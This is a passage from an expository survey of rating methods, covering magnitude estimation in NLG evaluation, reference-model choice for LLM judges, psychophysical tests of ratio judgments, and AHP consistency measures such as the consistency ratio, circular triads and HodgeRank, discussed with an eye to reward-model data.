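Novikova and colleagues responded with *RankME* (2018), a method in which raters see several outputs together and give each one a number relative to a human-written reference, which counts as 100. This made ratings more consistent than traditional ones. The E2E NLG Challenge, a competition between programs that turn structured facts into sentences, then used the method to compare 20 systems and a baseline. Workers saw five outputs for the same facts at a time and rated naturalness and overall quality in separate tasks,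 to keep one rating from influencing the other (*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, 2019).

*Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) reports that the organizers collected 4,239 sets of five ratings for naturalness and 2,979 for quality. They then ranked the results with TrueSkill, a rating algorithm first developed for games, which used only the order of the workers' ratings and ignored the margins between them. The gain in consistency was still useful for ordering the outputs, but the competition provides no evidence that an output rated 80 was twice as good as one rated 40.

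Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, compared four ways of rating chatbot replies. They took 50 Reddit conversations, with replies from three models, and recruited 40 online workers for each method. One group used a 6-point scale, and another ranked the replies from best to worst. The other two groups used magnitude estimation, with the human reply from the original conversation as the reference item. This reply always had a value of 100 for one group, while for the other an automatic formula calculated its value for each conversation.

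| Agreement between raters | 6-point scale | Ranking | Reference fixed at 100 | Reference number calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Coherence | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The fixed modulus of 100 gave the highest agreement on both criteria, although its 0.95 for readability was the only figure in the table not significant at the 0.001 level. Comparing the last two columns comes close to testing a change of modulus with the same reference item. But the calculated numbers also varied between conversations, and the formulas used to calculate them had almost no relationship with human ratings. Raters may have agreed less because the number kept changing, or because it often made no sense for the reply it was attached to.

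High agreement can also be an artifact of the rating method. On the 6-point scale, ratings of readability and coherence were barely correlated (0.1). With magnitude estimation, the correlation was 0.79 when the reference was fixed at 100 and 0.77 when its value was calculated. A reply can be readable but unrelated to the conversation, so it would be odd if the two qualities were really so closely linked in output from the same three models. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Some people may also use larger numbers than others for everything, which would link the two ratings regardless of the quality of the replies.

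*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) reports a follow-up experiment that tested what happens when the reference is removed. The researchers randomly assigned 77 online workers to four groups of 18 to 22. Two groups saw the human reply with its value of 100, and two saw neither the reply nor the number. Within each pair, one group rated readability and coherence on the same screen and the other rated them on separate screens.

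With both questions on one screen, the average rating was 58.9 without the reference and 72.9 with it. On separate screens, it was 61.3 without the reference and 69.0 with it. The reference raised readability ratings more (from 65.0 to 83.1 on the shared screen) than coherence ratings (from 52.9 to 62.7). Agreement between raters mostly rose too. On separate screens, agreement about coherence rose from 0.15 to 0.73, but agreement about readability fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.84.

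Santhanam and colleagues interpret both results as anchoring. The higher averages are weak evidence for that on their own, because people without a reference have no common unit. Someone who privately counts an ideal reply as 80 and gives a machine's reply 59 has made much the same judgment as someone who gives it 73 out of 100. The increase in agreement is also ambiguous. People might agree more because the reference gives them a common unit, which would make their ratings more useful, or because it pulls their answers toward 100, which would make the ratings more alike without making them more useful.

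The experiment can't separate the effect of the human reply from the effect of the number 100 because the two always appeared together. Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge this and planned to test them separately. Calling the same human reply 50 for some raters and 200 for others, much as Hellman and Zwislocki varied the number attached to a tone, would show how much the number affects ratings. Neither experiment gave raters a different reference reply for the same outputs, so Sprouse's two experiments on sentences remain the more direct evidence about changing the item. Santhanam and colleagues still recommend magnitude estimation, which 42 of the 77 workers preferred to a conventional rating scale.

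### Choosing a reference model for automated judges

Developers now often have a language model, instead of a person, judge which of two responses to a prompt is better. Comparing every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts takes 173,250 judgments, while comparing 21 of them with a single reference model takes about 16,000. Popular tests such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval therefore use one reference model, often a very strong one, and rank the others by how often they beat it.

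In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of reference model matters. They used 22 models that were current in 2025 and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, which cover programming, mathematics, puzzles and creative writing. Five judge models each compared every pair of responses to the same prompt, for a total of 866,250 verdicts. With these verdicts, the researchers could treat any of the 22 models as the reference, rank the models using only the comparisons with it, and check how closely that ranking matched the one from all pairs.

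Models in the middle of the ranking made the best references, and those at the top and bottom made the worst. Suppose a judge compares 20 models with a reference on one prompt and records only wins and losses. If the reference beats all 20 or loses to all 20, the results don't separate any of the 190 pairs of models. If it beats 10 and loses to 10, the results separate 100 pairs, because each of the 10 models that beat the reference comes out ahead of each of the 10 that lost to it.

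OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. The judges also recorded whether a win was slight or clear, which separates some models that lost to the same reference. Even so, when o3 was the reference, a pair of models got different verdicts only 45% of the time. The figure was 61% with the weaker o3 Mini, the best reference by this measure.

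With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the ranking that used o3 as the reference ordered 21 of the 231 pairs of models differently from the full ranking. The ranking that used Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model, differed on only 5. Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.82 for o3 and 0.96 for Gemma. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared the rankings with one based on people's votes on the website Chatbot Arena. The best and worst references differed by 0.18 to 0.31 in their agreement with the Arena ranking, depending on the judge. The best and worst of the five judges differed by 0.18 when each judged all pairs. A developer who carefully selects a judge and then uses the strongest available model as the reference could easily lose the agreement gained by choosing a better judge.

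The pattern was similar on AlpacaEval, where the correlation with the full ranking ranged from 0.60 to 0.96 across 11 possible references. Whether a model is middling depends on the set being compared, so a test of only very strong models needs a strong reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that 10 prompts were enough to identify the least informative references in advance.

Even with a good reference, a small test may not be enough. To detect that one model beats another in 55% of the cases where their verdicts differ, a tester needs 617 such cases. Getting that many takes about 1,370 prompts with o3 as the reference and about 1,010 with o3 Mini, but only 750 are available. With an average reference, a statistical test that counts only which model did better needs about 1,140 prompts, while one that also distinguishes slight from clear wins needs about 930. Cardinal information therefore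 modestly reduces the number of prompts needed, though this evidence comes from language models rather than people.

These results concern win rates against a reference, not ratio judgments, because the judges never estimated how many times better one response was than another. A strong reference caused trouble because judges gave the same verdict for so many different models. The results depend on verdicts being roughly consistent. Model judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on a single prompt, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues rely on averaging over hundreds of prompts to limit the effect of these inconsistencies.

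When people judge ratios against an excellent human reply worth 100, they can still give one chatbot's reply 80 and another's 60, so an excellent reference doesn't hide the difference between them. We therefore can't assume that the advice to choose a mediocre reference applies to methods like RankME without a separate experiment in which people rate the same replies against a poor, a mediocre and an excellent reference.

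## Whether the numbers people give behave like ratios

Researchers used magnitude estimation for forty years before anyone worked out exactly how its numbers must behave to count as ratios. Kattner and Ellermeier (2014), in *Fractionation of pitch intervals*, trace the two conditions to a 1996 article by the mathematical psychologist Louis Narens. Both apply when one ratio judgment builds on another. They are easiest to test with a task called ratio production, in which a listener hears a tone and sees a number, such as three, then turns up a second tone until it sounds three times as loud as the first.

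### Commutativity and multiplicativity

Suppose a listener doubles the loudness of a tone and, on a later trial, triples the loudness of the result. Commutativity holds if tripling first and doubling second gives the same final level. Multiplicativity holds if both orders give the level the listener sets when asked to make the original tone "six times as loud". Multiplicativity is the stronger condition, because if both orders match the sixfold setting, they must also match each other.

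Narens (2006), in *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture*, sets out what each condition implies, given some technical assumptions (for example, that a request for a larger ratio always produces a louder tone). If multiplicativity holds, there is a scale of perceived loudness, ψ, on which the numbers mean what they say. When a listener makes tone z sound p times as loud as tone x,

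ψ(z) = p × ψ(x)

If only commutativity holds, a ratio scale still exists, but the stated number needs converting:

ψ(z) = W(p) × ψ(x), so W(p) = ψ(z)/ψ(x)

Here p is the stated ratio, and the weighting function W converts it into the ratio of perceived loudness. For example, a listener might have W(2) = 2.5, W(3) = 4 and W(6) = 7. Starting from a loudness of 1, asking for twice the loudness gives 2.5, and then asking for three times that gives 10. The reverse order gives 4 and then also 10. Asking directly for six times gives only 7, so multiplicativity fails. The listener is still consistent, because "twice" multiplies loudness by the same factor whatever the starting tone. Ratios of loudness are meaningful for this person, even though the stated numbers don't equal them.

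Some distortions would be harmless because they could be corrected. If W(p) were p², then W(2) × W(3) would be 4 × 9 = 36, which is also W(6), so multiplicativity would hold. Replacing every perceived value with its square root would then make the ratios between them match the numbers people gave. If multiplicativity fails, W is not a power of p, and this kind of correction is impossible. Narens suspected from the start that multiplicativity was too strict a condition for people to meet.

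### Doubling and tripling loudness

Psychologists at the University of Regensburg reported the first test in 2000. Their ten listeners were eight students and the two experimenters. A half-second reference tone, usually at 40 or 55 dB, alternated with a second tone, which the listener adjusted with buttons until it seemed two, three, five, six or seven times as loud. On other trials, the reference was a tone that the listener had already set to two or three times the loudness of an earlier reference. Each listener made 15 adjustments of each type, in random order, over five sessions.

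Starting from 40 dB, one typical listener reached 86.5 dB by one two-step route and 86.9 dB by the other, a difference well within the noise. When asked to make the sound six times as loud in one step, the same listener set it to 81.9 dB.

The experimenters tested each listener separately at each starting level. They dropped one listener's data for the higher level because that person kept hitting the 95 dB safety limit. Commutativity held in 17 of the remaining 19 tests, and multiplicativity failed in 16 of those 17. In the pooled averages of seven listeners, successive doubling and tripling overshot the direct sixfold adjustment by about 5 dB, roughly five times the smallest difference people can notice. The two steps also produced a louder tone than listeners chose when asked directly for one seven times as loud. The experimenters extrapolated that the two steps were equivalent to a direct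 request for about nine times as loud, while Narens puts the figure at about twelve.

The two-step route also repeats any bias in how listeners adjust a tone. If they always turned it up slightly too far, they would overshoot twice. To check this, two listeners matched a tone to the reference and later made the result six times as loud, which also takes two adjustments. Doubling and tripling still ended 2.5 to 3.8 dB higher, so the extra step explains some of these two listeners' overshoot, but not most of it.

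The same data conflict with Stevens's power law, which has a single exponent, because the exponent was 0.76 from 40 dB and 1.35 from 55 dB. By those figures, asking for six times the loudness instead of three would add about 8 dB in the first case and 4.5 dB in the second. The safety limit might have held down the louder settings, though only 22 of 1,995 adjustments came worryingly close to it. The experimenters prefer the explanation that loudness grows faster at high levels. If so, ψ has a more complicated shape than Stevens thought, but it can still be a ratio scale.

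A later loudness experiment, from 2005, used fractions instead of multiples. Listeners turned tones down to a half, a third and a sixth of the reference loudness. Again, commutativity held and multiplicativity failed. In a parallel experiment on brightness, commutativity held for 8 of 11 people, and multiplicativity failed for 9 of the 10 tested for it.

In 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt extended the test across two senses. They asked 20 people, for example, to make a noise three times as loud as a gray square was bright, and then to make a square twice as bright as that noise was loud. Each person completed sequences that began with light and sequences that began with sound, which gave 40 tests each of commutativity and multiplicativity. Commutativity was violated in seven tests, compared with about four expected by chance, and multiplicativity in 17. So people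 may be able to place even loudness and brightness on a common scale, which is encouraging for asking raters to weigh different qualities of a text against each other. However, the evidence for commutativity was not strong, since a Bayesian analysis favored it over a violation by more than three to one in only eight of the 40 tests.

The violations of multiplicativity also differed in direction. When listeners adjusted loudness alone, the direct sixfold setting was usually lower than the two-step one, but across the two senses it tended to be higher. For half the participants, the Bayesian analysis favored multiplicativity in both directions. W therefore seems to depend on the person and the task. Researchers have estimated W from AHP tables, but a correction that works for one group of raters could make another group's numbers worse.

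### Ratios or differences?

Commutativity can't show whether people judge ratios. Suppose a listener responds to "twice" by adding 3 units of loudness and to "three times" by adding 5. Doubling and then tripling adds 8 units, as does tripling and then doubling, so commutativity holds. If the listener responds to "six times" by adding only 6 units, multiplicativity fails. This listener produces the Regensburg pattern without judging ratios.

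The psychologist Warren Torgerson suggested in 1961 that people perceive only one relation between two items, whether they are told to judge ratios or differences. He drew on an experiment by Garner, who had 18 listeners adjust the loudness of a tone to fall between two others, first making the two differences in loudness equal and then making the two ratios equal. If the outer tones have loudnesses of 4 and 16, the middle tone should be at 10 for equal differences and 8 for equal ratios. Thirteen of the listeners chose the same setting both times.

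Birnbaum (1980), in *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, argues that the single relation is subtraction. On this account, people asked for a "difference" between A and B report roughly s_A − s_B, where s is the perceived value. People asked for a "ratio" make the same subtraction but convert the result into a different kind of number:

"ratio" response = a × exp(b × (s_A − s_B))

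The constants a and b depend on the instructions. If the example responses are 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400, people may treat them as evenly spaced labels, so that each equal step in perceived difference doubles the response. Birnbaum and Mellers asked people for the "ratio" of the easterliness of Philadelphia to that of San Francisco. Easterliness has no zero, so the question makes little sense, but the answers fitted a ratio formula well. This can be explained if people subtract one position from the other and their responses grow exponentially with the difference. Suppose the distance from San Francisco to Philadelphia gets the largest example, 800, the reverse distance gets the smallest, 12.5, and a distance of zero gets 100. Successive responses then differ by a factor of eight, although the person has compared only distances.

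Researchers can't test this account with judgments against a single reference, because dividing every item by the same value puts the items in the same order as subtracting that value. They instead use a factorial design, in which each person compares every item with every other. Items with values of 4 and 1 have a larger ratio than items with values of 7 and 3 (4 against 2.33), but a smaller difference (3 against 4). Someone who uses both operations should therefore rank the first pair higher when judging ratios and the second pair higher when judging differences.

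Birnbaum analyzed nine such experiments, with items ranging from tones and weights to adjectives describing people. In all of them, the "ratio" and "difference" responses ranked the pairs in nearly the same order. Rose and Birnbaum (1975), in *Judgments of differences and ratios of numerals*, found a similar result even with written numbers. Participants divided a line to match either the ratio or the difference between two numerals, and their responses in the two tasks were nearly identical.

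Rule and Curtis defended a theory with two operations, in which people perceive a ratio but exaggerate it when they give a number. The number is the perceived ratio raised to a power of about 1.47, so a perceived ratio of 4 becomes a response of about 7.7. This doesn't change the order of the ratios, so rankings from the ratio and difference tasks should still differ. When Birnbaum let the power vary to fit the data, it was above 3 in all but one of the nine experiments. With a power of 3, a response of 7 implies a perceived ratio of only about 1.9. When perceived values are that close together, ratios and differences rank pairs in almost the same order, so the two-operation theory fitted well only when its predictions were close to Birnbaum's. Even with the power set at 3, subtraction fitted better in eight of the nine experiments. The exception was the experiment on the likeableness of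 adjectives, which is probably the closest of the nine to judging text.

### The dispute over lifted weights

Rule, Curtis and Mullin published a counterexample in 1981, in which instructions to judge ratios and differences of weight produced different rankings. But each group of participants had made its ratio judgments against a different reference weight. Mellers, Davis and Birnbaum (1984), in *Weight of Evidence Supports One Operation for "Ratios" and "Differences" of Heaviness*, suspected that the groups had simply used numbers differently. They repeated the experiment with the same eight weights, from 20 to 290 g, which participants lifted by rings without seeing them, since the weights hung below a table. This time, each of 24 people compared all 64 combinations of weights many times under both instructions.

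For 21 of the 24 people, the instructions to judge ratios and to judge differences produced essentially the same ranking. One of the other three volunteered that he had worked out that there were eight weights, numbered them from 1 to 8, and calculated each ratio or difference from those numbers. This is a good way to follow the instructions, but it replaces the perceived values with ranks.

As with the dot patterns, the examples in the instructions changed the size of the "ratios" people gave. When the examples went up to 4, the average response for the heaviest weight compared with the lightest was 11. When they went up to 32, it was 25. A third group, with a modulus of 100 and examples up to 800, gave an average of 831, or 8.3 times the modulus. All three groups ranked the pairs in much the same order.

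In a second experiment, Mellers and colleagues gave each participant only one reference weight. One group judged the 290 g weight to be 5.6 times as heavy as a 56 g reference, and another judged it to be 11.7 times as heavy as an 84 g reference. The ratio should have been smaller for the heavier reference, but the examples given to that group went up to 32, while the other group's went up to only 4. Comparing groups like these can make it seem that people are making two kinds of judgment when they are only using different ranges of numbers.

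Rule and colleagues had expected that judging against many references would bias people toward a reference near the middle of the set, and that this bias might make "ratios" rank like "differences". Mellers and colleagues showed that, with such a bias, the two rankings should still have differed for these weights. They also point out that both studies used the same spacing of weights, which Rule and colleagues had chosen to reveal two operations. The evidence for one ranking therefore looks strong for heaviness. Length seems to be an exception, since one experiment found different rankings for ratios and differences of length.

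### What the single operation is

One ranking doesn't establish that people subtract. Narens argues that a single operation is what we should expect if people make ratio and difference judgments on the same ratio scale. It follows mathematically from such a scale that both kinds of adjustment are multiplications. Ellermeier, Narens and Dielmann tested this in 2003 by asking six listeners to triple a tone's loudness and to increase it by the difference between two other tones, in either order. The order matters if a listener really triples and adds. Starting at 10, tripling and then adding 5 makes 35, but adding 5 and then tripling makes 45. The order made no reliable difference for four of the six listeners.

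Narens takes commutativity as support for a common ratio scale, but two additions would also commute. Replacing each perceived value s with exp(s) turns every addition into a multiplication, so the same settings fit either description. Even passing the stricter test, multiplicativity, wouldn't refute Birnbaum, because people who only subtract will pass it too if the conversion from differences to numbers is exactly exponential.

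A brightness experiment at the University of Padua tried to determine whether people multiply or add when asked to produce a ratio. Participants adjusted a lit square to be one to two and a half times as bright as a reference square, then used a line to rate the brightness of all the squares. If they had multiplied, the gap between the ratings for "one" and "two and a half" should have widened as the reference got brighter. The gap stayed about the same, as if people had added a fixed amount for each requested ratio. This conclusion depends on the ratings being evenly spaced. If people compress the ratings of bright squares, multiplication could also produce a constant gap. A further experiment, with disks of different areas, suggested that the ratings were not compressed in this way.

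Birnbaum breaks the tie differently, by asking for "ratios of differences". People can't sensibly say how many times as easterly Philadelphia is as San Francisco, but they can compare its distance from San Francisco with Denver's. In this task, people do seem to use both subtraction and division, because their answers fit a model in which they first subtract two values and then divide one difference by another. Treating ordinary "ratio" judgments as ratios would then require either a much more complicated rule for these comparisons or different perceived values for the two tasks.

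Reward models need judgments about ratios of differences, such as how many times as big the improvement from A to B is as the improvement from C to D. If Birnbaum is right, raters may be able to make these judgments properly even though they can't say how many times as good one response is as another.

### The trouble with thinking in ratios

In 2021, researchers in Germany tested whether people understand the numerical scale. They showed 20 people a gray rectangle, assigned its brightness the number 10, and had them rate eight others against it. In one condition, brighter rectangles got higher numbers, and in the other, darker ones did. A rectangle twice as bright as the reference should therefore get 20 in the first condition and 5 in the second. After the researchers converted the reversed ratings to the first scale, the two sets should have matched. Instead, the reversed condition gave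 a more extreme rating for the brightest rectangle and a less extreme one for the darkest.

The likely reason is that people think in distances. The numbers 5 and 15 are equally far from 10, but 5 means half as bright and 15 means only one and a half times as bright. People therefore report more extreme ratios for whichever items have to fit between 0 and 10.

In a second experiment, one group first said whether a rectangle was brighter or darker than the reference and then answered with a number of at least 10, so 20 could mean twice as bright or twice as dark. The estimated exponent was 0.55 for this group and 0.44 for a group that used the usual method. A straight line fitted the new method's results better than a power function did, but a power function fitted the usual method's results better. For judgments of redness, the new method lowered the exponent from 1.99 to 1.73, but a power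 function still fitted better than a straight line. The lopsided scale therefore accounts for only part of the curve. Raters who compare two responses could use the same two-step procedure, first saying which is better and then how much better.

### What "three times as good" could mean

Suppose a rater says that response B is three times as good as A, and that C is three times as good as B. If we take these numbers at face value, C is nine times as good as A. On Narens's weaker interpretation, B is W(3) times as good as A, and C is W(3) times as good as B. The two ratios are still equal, but a rater who compares C with A directly might say it is six or twelve times as good.

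On Birnbaum's account, C is as far above B as B is above A. If people convert these distances to numbers exponentially, the logarithm of a stated ratio measures the size of the improvement, so "nine times as good" means an improvement twice as large as "three times as good". This would suit a reward model, but the unit would depend on the examples in the instructions. Mellers and colleagues raise a related objection to Saaty's AHP, which multiplies and adds weights derived from "ratio" judgments. If people subtract when asked for ratios, those weights are exponentials of the values they perceive, and adding them is hard to justify.

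Sentence acceptability may not meet even the weaker condition. Sprouse had already found that two reference sentences produced numbers that no change of unit could reconcile. In 2011 he adapted Narens's approach to test commutativity for acceptability, and it did not hold. According to Schütze and Sprouse, in *Judgment Data*, the participants could not make ratio comparisons between sentences, perhaps because there is no such thing as zero acceptability. They may have been using magnitude estimation as an ordinary rating scale with no upper limit.

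If people subtract, a missing zero can't be the whole explanation, because subtraction needs no zero and adding fixed amounts also satisfies commutativity. The way people turn differences into numbers would also have to change with the reference sentence, as it did between groups with different reference weights. Judgments of the quality of a chatbot's answer, which also lacks an obvious zero, may fail the test too. If they do, "three times as good" would mean that the rater prefers B, probably by more than if the rater had said "one and a half times", but arithmetic on the numbers would not be justified.

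## How the AHP consistency index is computed and what it detects

A rater's ratios in the AHP often violate cardinal consistency, and then no set of weights can reproduce them all. *Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices* (Williams and Crawford, 1980) gives the example of an expert whose ratios are 2 for A to B, 3 for B to C and only 4 for A to C. An analyst has to choose weights that come close to these ratios and then decide whether the ratios are good enough to use.

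### From judged ratios to weights

The analyst puts the answers in a table, where the entry a_ij, in row i and column j, is how many times better the rater judged item i to be than item j. The rater judges each pair only once, and the analyst fills in the reverse comparison as the reciprocal, a_ji = 1/a_ij.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |

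On Saaty's standard scale, 1 means that two items are equally good, 3 means a weak preference, 5 a strong one and 9 an absolute one. Raters can also use the numbers in between, and entries run from 1/9 to 9. *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (Obata and Shiraishi, 2026) cites a count showing that only 343 of the 24,137,569 possible tables for four items are perfectly consistent.

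Every entry in an item's row provides an estimate of that item's weight. If A is four times as good as C, and C has a weight of 0.12, then A should have a weight of about 0.48. In a consistent table of n items, all n estimates of an item's weight agree, so they add up to n times the weight. Saaty (1977), in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, extends this to inconsistent tables by looking for weights w for which the estimates add up to the same multiple of every item's weight:

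a_i1·w_1 + a_i2·w_2 + … + a_in·w_n = λmax·w_i, for every item i

λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the table, and the list of weights is its principal eigenvector. The table always has exactly one such list with positive weights that add up to one.

The main alternative takes logarithms, which turn ratios into differences:

ln a_ij = ln w_i − ln w_j + error

The analyst chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. For a complete table, each weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the item's row, the nth root of the product of its entries. In the example, A's row gives the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2. The rows for B and C give 1.14 and 0.44. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12. They imply that A is 1.75 times as good as B, B is 2.62 times as good as C, and A is 4.58 times as good as C. The fit spreads the contradiction evenly, changing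 each of the expert's answers by a factor of 1.14.

For three items, the eigenvector and logarithmic methods always give the same weights. For larger tables, Williams and Crawford prefer the logarithmic method because people can do it by hand, it comes from a standard statistical model, and it did better in their simulations as the tables became more inconsistent. Saaty and his co-authors argue that only the eigenvector method recovers the right ranking from a slightly inconsistent table. Bernasconi, Choirat and Seri, in *The Analytic Hierarchy Process and the Theory of Measurement*, cite a proof by Genest and Rivest that the two methods give nearly the same weights when errors are small, so the choice then makes little practical difference.

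### The consistency index and the 0.1 cut-off

Saaty proved that λmax equals n if the table is consistent and is larger than n if it isn't. The consistency index (CI) is based on the excess:

CI = (λmax − n)/(n − 1)

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent formula from Saaty's work that makes the index easier to understand. If e is the factor by which an answer differs from the ratio of the two weights, the CI is half the average of e + 1/e − 2 over all pairs. For each pair, e + 1/e − 2 is zero if the answer fits the weights exactly and 0.5 if it is off by a factor of two in either direction. In the expert's table, e is about 1.14 or its reciprocal for every pair, which gives a CI of 0.009.

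Random answers produce a higher CI in larger tables, so Saaty divides by a random index (RI):

CR = CI/RI

To find the RI, researchers use a computer to fill many tables of the same size with random numbers from the scale between 1/9 and 9, each equally likely, and average the tables' CIs. Saaty's values include 0.58 for three items, 0.90 for four and 1.41 for eight. Published values vary slightly between simulations. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (Ágoston and Csató, 2021) uses 0.884 for four items and notes that the RI also depends on the largest number on the scale.

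By convention, analysts accept a table if its CR is at most 0.1, meaning it is no more than a tenth as inconsistent as the average random table. According to Obata and Shiraishi, Saaty first applied the 0.1 cut-off to the CI, with no theoretical basis, and later moved it to the CR. Bozóki, Fülöp and Poesz, in *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold*, cite a 1982 statistical analysis in support of the cut-off but consider any such rule a heuristic. Saaty later proposed stricter limits of 0.05 for three items and 0.08 for four.

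Random numbers are a low standard, because few raters answer at random. It's also unclear whether a CR of 0.1 represents the same quality of judgment in a small table as in a large one. And because the CR is an average, it can be low despite a few bad answers if most of the others are good. *On Inconsistency Indices and Inconsistency Axioms in Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) contrasts the CR with an index by Koczkodaj that measures the worst inconsistency in the table.

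### Worked examples with three items

For three items, there is a simple formula for λmax. Let t be the ratio of A to C implied by the other two answers, divided by the rater's direct answer:

t = a_AB × a_BC / a_AC

λmax = 1 + t^(1/3) + t^(−1/3)

Suppose a rater says that A is 3 times as good as B, B is 3 times as good as C, and A is 3 times as good as C. The first two answers imply that A is 9 times as good as C, so t is 9/3 = 3. The cube root of 3 is 1.442 and its reciprocal is 0.693, which makes λmax 3.136. The CI is 0.136/2 = 0.068, and dividing by 0.58 gives a CR of 0.12.

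| A to B | B to C | A to C | t | CR | Accepted at 0.1? | Cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.02 | yes | no |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.12 | no | no |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.48 | no | no |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1/1.2 | 1.73 | 0.03 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 8 | 0.43 | no | yes |

The rater who answers 3, 3, 3 ranks the items clearly but still fails the consistency check. The rater who answers 9, 9, 9 fails badly, though the scale may be at fault. If A is 9 times as good as B, and B is 9 times as good as C, the consistent third answer, for A against C, is 81, but the scale stops at 9. The AHP's rules recommend grouping items so that they don't differ this much.

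In the last two rows, the rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking can agree with all three preferences, but when the rater judges each item only 1.2 times as good as the next, the CR is 0.03 and the table passes. Saaty's stricter limit of 0.05 for three items wouldn't change which tables pass.

The consistency ratio (CR) measures departures from cardinal consistency, so it isn't a test for preference cycles. Cardinal consistency requires that a rater's ratio of A to B, multiplied by their ratio of B to C, equal their ratio of A to C. Raters whose ratios don't multiply this way, like most of the listeners in the loudness experiments, will have a raised CR even if they answer every question carefully.

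Among three items, a cycle can pass only if the scale allows ratios between 1 and 2, because the mildest whole-number cycle, the cycle of 2s, fails. In a larger table, a cycle of 2s can pass. Iida's *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix* discusses an eight-item table that has an acceptable CI of 0.073 but contains contradictory preferences. One wrong answer is enough to produce such a table. Suppose eight items have true values of 2, 1, 4, 1, 4, 1, 4 and 1, and a rater judges every ratio perfectly except that the second item comes out twice as good as the third instead of a quarter as good. (Iida prints this answer as 4, but the reported CI matches an answer of 2.) The first three items now form the cycle of 2s from the table above, and the same answer creates five more contradictions that involve ties. The cycle has a CR of 0.43 on its own,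 but the full eight-item table has a CR of only 0.05.

Random answers can also pass in small tables. With an RI of 0.58, a three-item table passes whenever t is between about 0.36 and 2.76. A rater who picked numbers at random from Saaty's scale would pass about 22% of the time.

### Counting cycles

An older index looks only at the direction of each preference. In 1940, the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith counted circular triads, which are sets of three items that form a preference cycle. For n items without ties, the count follows from how many comparisons each item wins and loses:

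circular triads = n(n² − 1)/24 − (1/8) × the sum over items of (wins − losses)²

Suppose one of four items beats the other three, and each of those three wins once. The differences between wins and losses are 3, −1, −1 and −1, and their squares add up to 12. The formula gives 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 cyclic triad, so the three weaker items must form a cycle. The coefficient is one minus the ratio of this count to the largest possible number of cyclic triads, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 when there are as many cycles as possible.

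The count of circular triads treats 1.2 and 9 alike, so it catches the small cycle that the CR misses and accepts both 3, 3, 3 and 9, 9, 9. It is also easier to interpret, because it can be compared with the count for a rater who chooses by tossing a coin. Such a rater avoids a cycle among three items three times out of four, so finding no cycle means little. Even with five items, a coin-tosser produces a ranking with no cycles 12% of the time. Iida gives limits for larger sets. For eight items, which can have up to 20 circular triads, a coin-tosser gets seven or fewer less than 5% of the time.

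Ties don't fit this method well. Iida removes them before counting, by merging tied items or asking the rater to reconsider. A rater who often finds two answers equally good would need to reconsider many judgments.

### Separating scores from cycles

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, combine the two approaches in a method known as HodgeRank. They split a table of preference strengths, such as the logarithms of judged ratios, into a part that scores can explain and a part that consists only of cycles. The scores come from the same least-squares calculation as the logarithmic weights. For each set of three items, they also measure how far the logarithms are from summing to zero around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. This measure is the logarithm of t, and it extends Kendall and Babington Smith's count by including the size of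 each contradiction.

In the 3, 3, 3 table, the scores imply that A is 2.08 times as good as B, B is 2.08 times as good as C, and A is 4.33 times as good as C. The cyclic part, a factor of 1.44 at each step around the loop, raises the first two ratios from 2.08 to 3 and lowers the third from 4.33 to 3. The scores account for 89% of the sum of squared logarithms and the cycle for the other 11%. The split is the same for 9, 9, 9, although that table's CR is four times as high. For the cycle of 1.2s, all three items get the same weight, so the cycle accounts for the whole sum.

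The two measures disagree because the CR compares a rater's contradictions with those of random tables whose entries go up to 9, while HodgeRank compares them with the differences that the same rater reports between the items. A cautious rater who never gives a ratio above 1.4 will therefore pass any three-item CR test, whatever the answers. HodgeRank's comparison seems more useful for a reward model, which has to learn the reported differences. But a low share for the scores doesn't prove that the rater is careless, since the items may be about equally good.

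HodgeRank also works when some pairs have not been compared. Ágoston and Csató give an example with four items in which each item is judged to be twice the next, but the first is judged to be only four times the fourth instead of eight. If nobody has compared the first with the third or the second with the fourth, no set of three items can be checked, and the contradiction appears only when all four comparisons are taken together. Jiang and colleagues separate such contradictions from those within sets of three. If nearly all the contradictions are within sets of three, they suggest, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable, but the order of items far apart may still be sound. For example, people might disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, while nearly all prefer caviar to any of them.

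### Why one reference item leaves nothing to check

When a rater judges every item against one reference, the answers fill only one row of the table. Saaty notes that one row of a consistent table determines the rest, so a table calculated from one row always has a CR of 0. If A is 3 times as good as the reference and B is 6 times as good, the calculated entry for B over A is 2, even if the rater would have said 5 when comparing them directly.

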